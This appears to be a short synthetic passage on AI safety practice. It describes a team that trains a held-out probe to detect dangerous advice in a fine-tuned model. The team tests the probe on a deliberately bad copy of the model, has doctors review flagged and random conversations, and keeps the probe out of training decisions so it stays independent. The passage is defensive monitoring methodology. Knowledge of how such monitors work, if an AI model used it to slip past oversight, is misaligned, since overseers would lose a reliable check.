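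Meanwhile, a colleague who took no part in the repairs has collected new examples of safe and dangerous advice and used them to train a probe. The colleague trains it on the finished model because directions can shift during fine-tuning, then checks that the probe also detects the copy trained on bad advice. Nobody has used this probe to choose data, steer the model or decide when to stop training. The team runs it on 1,000 test conversations with several system prompts, and doctors read the 20 with the highest scores and 100 others chosen at random. They find no dangerous advice, so the team releases the model and keeps the probe to select conversations for review. If the team later uses the probe's results to retrain the model, it will need a new held-out detector for the next version.
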